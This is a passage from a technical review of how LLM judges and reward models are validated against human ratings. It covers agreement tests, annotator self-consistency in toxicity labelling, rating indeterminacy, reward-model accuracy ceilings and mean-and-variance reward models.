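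SummEval also showed a weakness in the test. Of the experts' consistency scores, 89% were 5s, and the small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s. It passed on consistency, although its scores across SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. When one score is much more common than the others, a judge can pass by repeating it, so Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight.

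The original test assumes that the same people rate many of the same items, which is often not true of crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one human label per item with the judge's and measures how much the panel's alpha falls. By default, disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, may rise by at most 10%. A human alpha of 0.8 may therefore fall by 0.02 and one of 0.3 by 0.07, so the test is more lenient on subjective tasks. Even so, only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, which the readability ratings barely reach.

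Both tests measure how closely a judge matches the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that the optimal judge under their method always gives the panel's majority label or average score. A judge would therefore score lower for correcting a mistake that most of the raters made.

### Can agreement show that a judge is better than people?

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* offers a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average person without knowing the correct answers. It combines two bounds. As described earlier, people's average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, if they tend to be right on the same items. The other bound is that a model's agreement with the majority label cannot exceed the model's own accuracy. If a model's agreement with the majority is higher than the square root of human agreement, the model must therefore be more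 accurate than the average person:

$$\text{human accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{human agreement}} < \text{model–majority agreement} \le \text{model accuracy}$$

The last step requires that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. If so, the items where the model agrees with a wrong majority are offset, on average, by items where the model is right and the majority is wrong.

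On SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, a model called SemBERT qualified for certification under the theorem because it agreed with the majority on 91.9% of items, above the 90.4% bound on human accuracy. On movie reviews sorted into five levels of sentiment, the best model did not qualify, because it reached 59.1%, below even the looser estimate of 66.0% for people. The theorem's assumptions held in two tests with known answers, in which people picked out the most common colour or shape in a picture. They are less safe for SNLI, because a model trained on human labels can learn the mistakes that people share.

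A more basic problem on subjective tasks is that the theorem assumes every item has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations. Suppose people's 84 to 16 split on every item in the earlier example is purely a matter of taste. The bound on human accuracy is about 85%, or 89% with the stricter formula for five raters, while a judge that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of five people 97% of the time. The judge would count as superhuman under the theorem even though it has only learned which taste is more common.

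Better evidence would have to come from outside the ratings. Researchers could check a commit message against the code change it describes, and compare a readability score with how quickly programmers understand the snippet. If a judge predicted those outcomes better than human raters did, that would support calling it the better judge.

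## Toxicity labels: noise, settled disagreement and forced choices

Suppose six of ten people call an online comment toxic and four call it acceptable. All ten may be wavering and might answer differently tomorrow, they may have settled views, or most may find both answers defensible and have picked one only because the form required it. The labels look identical in each case, but the sensible response differs. A developer can average out wavering, but has to decide whose view to follow when people have settled views, and may need to change the form when they find both answers defensible. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in toxicity labelling, where some large datasets contain repeat labels from the same people.

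### Estimating each person's stable label

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the noise from annotators' inconsistent answers while keeping their settled disagreements. They defined a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. They then tested classifiers against each annotator's primary label instead of one majority label per comment.

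The method starts from how often people contradict themselves. If each label has a probability $p$ of differing from the person's primary label, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is such a slip. The rate of self-disagreement $r$ is therefore

$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each comment had labels from 4 to 10 people, and the data included 100,696 repeat labels. Because people rarely change their minds about obvious cases, they grouped the comments by how evenly the labels split and estimated the slip rate $p$ for each group. On comments where labels split roughly 60–40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6%.

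Slips push the labels towards an even split, so removing them does the reverse. If a share $q$ of the labels say "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

$$q^* = \frac{q - p}{1 - 2p}$$

For a comment with 60% "toxic" labels, this gives about 65%. If $q$ is smaller than $p$, the method treats all the "toxic" labels as slips.

Measured performance was much lower against primary labels than against majority labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label has a ROC AUC of 1.0 against majority labels but only 0.734 against primary labels. A real classifier, built to a popular design from a public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The hypothetical classifier also found only 49% of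 the "toxic" primary labels, so about half of those labels were on comments most people considered acceptable.

Most of this drop comes from disagreement between people. When Gordon and colleagues compared the imaginary classifier with the raw individual labels, which include slips, its ROC AUC was 0.697, so removing the slips raised it by only 0.037. The drop was much smaller for tasks with clearer answers. Such a classifier reached 99.7% accuracy against primary labels for choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1% for recognising objects in images, but only 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles.

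Gordon and colleagues describe these scores as the highest any classifier could reach, which is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC. Their hypothetical classifier answers only yes or no, and one that gave higher scores to comments that more people find toxic could exceed 0.734. That figure also depends on how $p$ is estimated. An alternative method that uses patterns in who agrees with whom, instead of repeat labels, gave 0.806 on the same data.

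To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues used 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took that person's most common answer as the true primary label. The correction closed about 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC. The corrected scores are therefore better estimates, but still far from exact.

### How often people contradict themselves

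*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains why repeat labels are especially useful on subjective tasks. Two people may have different favourite ice creams, but each should give the same answer when asked again. Researchers collect repeat labels far less often than they compare labels from different people, and most studies that collect them are small.

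*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people label their preferences. People compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is plausible, but with so few pairs it could be chance. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so 58.6% does not mean that slight preferences are almost random. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" pairs to evaluate their reward model, so its results describe clear preferences.

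Reported self-agreement on offensive language varies widely between studies. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of a research team labelled toxic text with an average consistency of 86% to 91%, depending on the labelling scheme. *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of language that demeans autistic people, reports an average self-agreement score of 0.21, up from −0.06 in preliminary tests of other labelling schemes. The negative score implies that the scale corrects for chance, as kappa does, so the gap between the two studies may be smaller than it looks.

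The same person can also give different ratings to content with the same meaning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, another person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 such repeats from PRISM because the ratings differed, so these cases don't show how common the inconsistency is.

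People in other studies rate consistently but still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the quality rated, though different people's ratings of meaning had a rank correlation of only 0.45. Momentary noise is unlikely to explain most of that disagreement.

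An annotator can change a label without changing their reading of the text. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the exercise after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's earlier and later labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed the labels. In two of the myths, however, the expert often used the same label one step earlier or later in the story. Treating every such shift as a random error would exaggerate how much the interpretation had changed.

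Annotators may also change their labels in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts for subjectivity, and their initial scores correlated only weakly. When two of them rescored some of the texts, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores did with their own old ones. Some of the rise was expected, because some of these texts were chosen for large initial disagreements, which tend to shrink on a second attempt. But chance alone would not make two people agree more with each other than with their earlier selves, so they probably came to understand the scale in a similar way.

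### What one-off labels cannot show

Preference datasets usually contain one label per person per question, often without a record of who gave it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that researchers can learn only which answer people favour on average from such data. They cannot tell whether people disagree because they waver, hold different settled views or were forced to choose, no matter how many people answer.

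Their theorem concerns a choice between two answers, coded +1 and −1. In the model, someone who finds neither answer better but has to choose tosses a fair coin. Let $m$ be the average answer a person would give over many attempts. Across people, $m$ has mean $\mu$, the overall leaning, and variance $\tau$, the persistent disagreement. Let $\alpha$ be the share of responses that would be "neither" or "both" if the form allowed it.

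An even split shows the problem most clearly:

| What is going on | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds the answers equally good | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When each person labels an item once, the labels give only the table's column for two people, which is the same in every row. Asking the same people again shows which disagreements are settled, and letting them decline to answer separates wavering from forced choices. Measuring wavering, settled disagreement and forced choices separately requires both methods.

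The formula for persistent disagreement follows from multiplying pairs of answers. The product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is half of one minus the average product. For two different people the average product is $\mu^2$. For one person answering twice it is the average of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$. The two rates of disagreement are therefore

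$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1 - \mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1 - \mu^2 - \tau}{2}$$

and subtracting them gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two people disagree about a comment 30% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 12% of the time. The gap is 0.18, and $\tau$ is twice the gap, or 0.36. If nobody changed their answer, $\tau$ would be 0.60, so 60% of the disagreement (0.36/0.60) is persistent. The other 40% could be wavering, forced choices or a mixture. People who answer a forced choice by tossing a coin contradict themselves half the time, so a 12% rate of changed answers means forced choices can make up at most 24% of the responses.

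The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Jigsaw's comments with a 60–40 split. Two people would disagree about such a comment 48% of the time, and people disagreed with themselves 29% of the time, so about 40% of the disagreement is persistent. After Gordon and colleagues' correction, two people's primary labels would still differ 45% of the time. The results are compatible because a primary label records which way a person leans but not how firmly. Someone who would call a comment toxic six times out of ten gets the same primary label as someone who would always call it toxic.

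Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that met its assumptions. Each question had 512 one-off labels and up to 64 pairs of repeat labels, far more than the 4 to 10 labels on most Jigsaw comments. With five labels on an evenly split question, their simplest estimate of $\tau$ would be too low by 0.20 on average, though they also give a corrected version. In practice, a researcher would have to average the two rates of disagreement over many comments. This would measure persistent disagreement in the dataset as a whole, but not on individual comments.

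Real people also depart from the assumptions. The persistent share will look too large if they remember their first answers and so contradict themselves less, and too small if they change their minds for good between the two sessions. The assumption of a fair coin is probably the weakest. If a person always answers "not toxic" when both answers seem defensible, repeat labels will make that habit look like a firm opinion.

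### Forced choices and defensible answers

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the first version of their work on rating indeterminacy, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how such habits affect the evaluation of model judges. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could consider more than one rating reasonable or correct. On a forced-choice form the rater must pick one, whereas on a response-set form the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable, which can be "toxic", "not toxic" or both.

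Suppose everyone thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a set of borderline comments, but 80% choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. A judge that always answers "not toxic" will agree with a random person 80% of the time, and a judge that always answers "toxic" will agree 20% of the time. People accept every answer from both judges, so the 60-point gap measures only whether a judge picks the label that most people pick when they have to choose.

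Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices are not enough to recover response sets (the answers raters consider reasonable), even if raters make no mistakes, unless the form has an option for every possible set. For a yes-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form without the extra option. Raters' random errors affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. Random errors tend to lower every judge's agreement with the raters, while raters' habit of picking a particular answer in borderline cases can favour one judge over another.

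They then compared five judges on Civil Comments, the collection from which Jigsaw's data come. The original raters had not marked response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", and tested different values for it. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of people would include "toxic" among their reasonable answers, and measured how often each judge made the same decision. The table shows the results for two of the judges.

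| Chance that the rater would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The usual method selects the judge that agrees most often with the majority's forced choice. The forced choices are the same in every row, so this method always selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, Mistral Small makes the right decision more often than Claude, and choosing Claude means a loss of 34%, the figure Guerdan and colleagues highlight. At 40%, the loss would be 58%.

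These numbers are weak evidence about which model identifies toxicity better. Mistral Small's score rises from 0.06 to 1.00 as more comments count as toxic, as it would if the model called nearly every comment toxic. Still, the case shows that an unmeasured assumption about borderline comments can reverse the choice of judge.

No measure of agreement selected the best judge under every assumption. One alternative is the mean squared error between the share of people who would accept each answer and the judge's estimate of that share. It did well at 30% and 40%, but at 0% it selected Mistral Small, which made the right decision on only 6% of comments. The published version tests nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks, according to a summary on daily.dev, and still recommends this type of measure. In that version, Guerdan and colleagues report that their approach improves the selected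 judge's performance by up to 31%.

Both versions would be more convincing with response sets collected from people. There is some direct evidence, though, that users forgive mistakes on borderline items. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by topic. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one erred on easy sentences, another on difficult ones, and the third on sentences where both labels were plausible. People judged a classifier to be more accurate when its mistakes were on harder sentences. Scoring against primary labels misses this because it gives no credit for an answer that the person would have accepted but not chosen.

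### Error to average away, or signal to keep

Treating disagreement as error is most justified when the labels are meant to apply a rule. A platform that has decided to remove slurs wants labellers to recognise slurs, not to judge whether the rule is a good one, so even firm and thoughtful disagreement counts as a labelling error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, because the labellers extend the designers' own judgment. Its main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to reject labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

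There is also good evidence that some disagreement disappears when people understand the task better. The two Estonian annotators agreed much more on their second attempt, and clearer definitions more than doubled agreement among Nakamura and colleagues' coders. Keeping the original disagreement as a record of different perspectives would have preserved confusion about the instructions.

Inconsistent raters may also bias the average. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If those raters were careless, including their scores in the average made the prompts look less harmful than they were.

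That result may also be because raters who score nearly everything between 90 and 100 have less room to be inconsistent than raters who use the middle of the scale. Removing inconsistent raters may then remove people who are more lenient but not necessarily less careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

The opposing view is that disagreement carries information that a single label discards. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, trace this view to work by Aroyo and Welty in 2015. Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) extended the argument to data, modelling and evaluation. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls the aim of minimising disagreement "a gross oversimplification", because disagreement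 can come from the annotator, the data or the context.

The main reason to keep disagreement in toxicity labels is that majority labels can hide who objects to a comment. Majority voting removes about half of the "toxic" primary labels in Jigsaw's data. The outvoted annotators may also differ from the rest in relevant ways. Mokhberian and colleagues cite a study in which conservative annotators were more likely to call posts in African American dialect offensive. The majority label for such posts therefore depends on which annotators were on the panel.

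If all disagreement between raters were momentary, knowing who gave a label would not help to predict it. Models that predict individual raters' labels can test this directly. Mokhberian and colleagues trained a model that learns a set of numbers for each rater and combines them with its representation of the text. They compared its F1 score with that of a standard model trained on majority labels. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

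| Labels | Majority-label model, all labels | Individual model, all labels | Majority-label model, average rater | Individual model, average rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 72.0 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 60.2 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 72.0 | 80.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 |

Using the rater's identity improved the predictions on every dataset, so some of the disagreement is stable. The gains were only one to three points when every rater counted equally, probably because many raters had provided few labels. Part of the improvement could come from learning how severe each rater is, so the improvement is weaker evidence that people disagree about which tweets are toxic.

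Perspectivist models work least well for the people whose views they are supposed to preserve. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. It found no significant evidence that predictions were worse for raters who had labelled fewer texts. The raters who disagreed more may hold unusual views that the algorithms fail to learn, or they may label less carefully. Having them label the same texts again would distinguish the two, because people with unusual but firm views would give the same answers.

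### Evidence that would decide for a given dataset

A researcher can first ask some of the annotators to label the same comments again, once they have had time to forget their answers. If they contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another, little of the disagreement is stable, and averaging the labels is reasonable. If they rarely contradict themselves, averaging produces a compromise between different views. The test needs fairly few labels. If the true rate of self-disagreement is 12%, 500 repeat labels spread over many people would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

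When people label the comments a second time, the form should also let them mark both answers as reasonable. If many do, the original forced choices are a poor reference for evaluating a judge, even if they were consistent. Some people should use the old form again, because otherwise a change in the answers could come from either the delay or the new form.

Settled disagreement can still come from a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Because each labels consistently, repeat labels will make their disagreement look like a difference in values. *VariErr NLI* (2024) separates errors from legitimate variation by having annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations are valid. Clarifying the instructions is another way to tell the two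 apart, since it should reduce a misunderstanding but not a difference in values.

If the disagreement remains after all this, whether to count it as error depends on what the labels are for. A company enforcing its own policy can do so, provided it describes the result as agreement with its policy and not with people in general. If the labels are meant to show how the public would react to a comment, the disagreement is part of what they should measure, so the best reference is the share of people who hold each view. A judge that predicts only the majority's answer leaves that information out.

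## Preference labels: what limits a reward model's accuracy

Most reward models learn from the same kind of one-off, forced choices that make toxicity labels hard to interpret. To test a reward model, developers hold back some of the compared answer pairs and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Random scores would give 50% accuracy. Because people disagree about which answer is better, 70% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much they disagree.

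### Accuracy and labeller agreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. For two-option labels, that agreement rate implies a ceiling of between 73% and 84% on accuracy at predicting one labeller's choice. The reward models reached 72.4% for labellers who had contributed to their training data and 69.6% for labellers who had not. The first figure may be at the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it.

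An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), contains enough information to narrow the range. Its labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. One labeller matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers matched it 77% of the time. If $d$ is the lead of the more popular answer, as before, a majority of three agrees with a fourth person at the rate

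$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3\overline{d^2} - \overline{d^4}}{4}$$

The majority of three labellers would have stayed at 72% if people were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and would have reached 78% if they divided by the same margin on every pair. The actual figure, 77%, is close to the second case. If the researchers count as extra labellers, it implies a ceiling between about 80% and 83%. This range is sensitive to rounding, and its lower end would fall to 78% if the figure were 76%. If InstructGPT's labellers disagreed in a similar pattern, its reward models were roughly 8 to 11 points below their ceiling.

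Recent accuracies are not much higher. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested standard reward models against every annotator's label in two datasets of chatbot answers and found accuracies of 64% to 68%. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human votes from a chatbot arena, excluding ties. The better model was 88% accurate on mathematics but only 72% to 74% accurate on coding and general requests, and the other was 57% to 66% accurate outside mathematics.

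Neither paper reports how often two people agreed on the same pairs, so it is hard to tell how close these models come to the ceiling. *UrbanAlign* (2026) reports both human agreement and accuracy for a system that predicts which of two street images people find safer, livelier or more boring. Two random halves of the voters chose the same image 83.5% of the time on average, while the system's accuracy was 72.4%. Human disagreement cannot explain that gap. For safety, the system's accuracy was almost equal to the agreement between halves, which was 81.6%. That level of agreement allows a ceiling of up to 90%, so the system may still have room to improve, although *UrbanAlign* suggests that the category is fully solved.

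### Benchmarks that remove disputed pairs

Many benchmarks remove or settle disagreements between labellers, which raises the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. If people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the ceiling is 75%. Suppose a developer then keeps only the pairs on which three labellers all agree. A quarter of the evenly split pairs pass this filter by chance, and they make up a fifth of the new test set. The ceiling is now 90%, so the same perfect model scores 15 points higher.

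The public version of HelpSteer2, one of Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, leaves out pairs with high disagreement. In *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed about helpfulness 70% of the time. The paper checked its automatic labels against pairs on which all three annotators had agreed.

Other benchmarks reduce disagreement during labelling. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) revised its instructions until the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, agreement among three annotators with PhDs rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. As with SummEval's experts, some annotators may have moved towards a colleague's opinion, in which case 85% overstates how often a new annotator would agree.

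*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, keeps pairs on which its five designers disagreed and reports two ceilings on how accurately a model can predict their majority choice. The first, 0.741, is the average share of votes that went to the winning design. Random voting would give about 0.69, because the winner always has at least three of the five votes. The second, 0.767, is the accuracy a perfect model would have if it were right on every pair with a 5–0 or 4–1 vote and guessed on every pair with a 3–2 vote. This implies that about 47% of pairs split 3–2.

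Both ceilings are probably too low. Together they imply vote counts close to what we would see if, in every pair, about 69% of designers preferred one design and 31% the other. A model that always picked the more popular design would then match a single designer 69% of the time, but the majority of five designers 83% of the time. A very good model could therefore exceed 0.78 without leaked data or faulty labels, although *TASTE* treats any accuracy above that as a likely sign of one or the other.

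### Why people disagree about answers

Zhang and colleagues studied what such filtering removes from two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

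The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several, and the table shows the main ones.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
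| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table makes that plausible, but without repeat labels, a stable preference for longer answers looks the same as near indifference.

Standard reward models do not distinguish these pairs from clear ones. One model, trained to predict pooled HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 apart when most called it a tie, and 1.34 apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. The table of how often a model judge declared a winner shows a similar pattern.

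| Annotators' labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a model maximises its accuracy by picking the more popular answer, however small the majority. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A developer who had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would therefore see their model score lower.

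Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure skills on which people agree, but the score would not reflect how a model handles divisive prompts, which made up a quarter to two fifths of these datasets.

### What a reward model learns from pooled choices

Annotators can disagree without invalidating the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the formula can hold even if each annotator's choices are fixed, as long as their personal biases vary in the same way for every pair of answers. This condition fails when people disagree more about some answers than others, as they do when the population contains groups with different needs.

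In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count if data is unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a random person prefers it to another answer.

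Suppose people compare a long, a medium and a short answer to the same question:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Long | Medium | Short |
| 45% | Short | Medium | Long |
| 5% | Medium | Long | Short |
| 5% | Medium | Short | Long |

People choose the medium answer over each of the others 55% of the time and split evenly between the long and short answers. The reward model fits these choices exactly by scoring the medium answer 0.20 points above both. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward would therefore give everyone medium answers, which only 10% of people rank first.

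Preference labels record the order of the answers but not how much better one is than another. The same rankings could therefore come from an answer that is a good compromise or from one that 90% of people find almost useless.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the strength of people's preferences matters. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these high-income users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of value from reading about the grant, while each low-income user gains 20. Including the information is then worth 3.2 units per user on average. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 points higher.

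Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value people place on an answer from comparisons alone, however many people make them. However, when disagreement has the same distribution for every answer, the reward model generally ranks answers by their average value. The problem is most worrying for requests where an answer matters a great deal to a minority.

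### Predicting a mean and a variance

One response is to predict how much people differ about an answer as well as how good it is on average. A mean-and-variance reward model gives answer A a mean $\mu_A$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and treats each person's value for the answer as a draw from a normal distribution. If the draws are independent, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

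$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. The text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in value for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both combined, so the method detected that the combined labels followed two different standards.

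Predicting the variance of each answer's score can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by a very low percentile of its predicted distribution, instead of the mean, reduced this to 20%. A related version that predicts probabilities for a set of fixed values reduced it to 13%. Both were about two points less accurate than the standard model on helpfulness.

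On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, however, Zhang and colleagues found that a mean-and-variance model trained this way was only 53% and 57% accurate. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, matched the standard models' accuracy, at 66% and 68%. It was also better at finding strongly divided pairs, with a ROC AUC of 0.62 and 0.58, while single-score models had values of 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing. An AUC near 0.6 is still too low to identify divided pairs reliably.

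The variance is hard to learn because preference labels reveal it only indirectly. If two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of people will prefer the first. Means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2 give the same 76%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, or adding the same constant to every mean, never changes the predicted preferences.

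A shared scale factor would not change which answers look most divisive. Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model data usually compare each answer with only one other, which is probably the larger practical problem. Each answer's variance then appears only in a sum with the other answer's variance, in the denominator of a fraction whose numerator, the difference between their means, is also unknown.

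Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels per answer, which record whether its value is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores for the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and half of people put an answer above the high threshold while 84% put it above the low one. The answer's mean and standard deviation are then both 1. If only 69% put it above the low threshold, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

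The table gives accuracies for reward models with 3 billion parameters. RewardBench mostly contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better, while PPE-P contains human preferences. The anchor labels in these rows came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Training data | Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% |
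| MultiPref | Mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The anchors help much more on RewardBench than on human preferences, and on MultiPref the plain Bradley-Terry model predicts human preferences best. Much of the gain may come from the stronger model's quality labels, which the comparison models did not receive. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same labels would test this.

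The anchors also contain no direct information about human disagreement. Each answer gets one score from another reward model or a model judge, and that score determines both of the answer's labels. The estimated variance therefore partly reflects how hard the score is to predict. Asking several people whether an answer is good, acceptable or bad would fit the theory better, but it would cost more.

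### Reward models for individual users

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular user would choose, so the most it can gain depends on how consistent each user is. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that two people disagree about a pair 30% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 12% of the time. A pooled model then has an accuracy ceiling between 70% and 82%. Applying the same formula to each person's agreement with themselves gives a ceiling between 88% and 94% for a personalised model.

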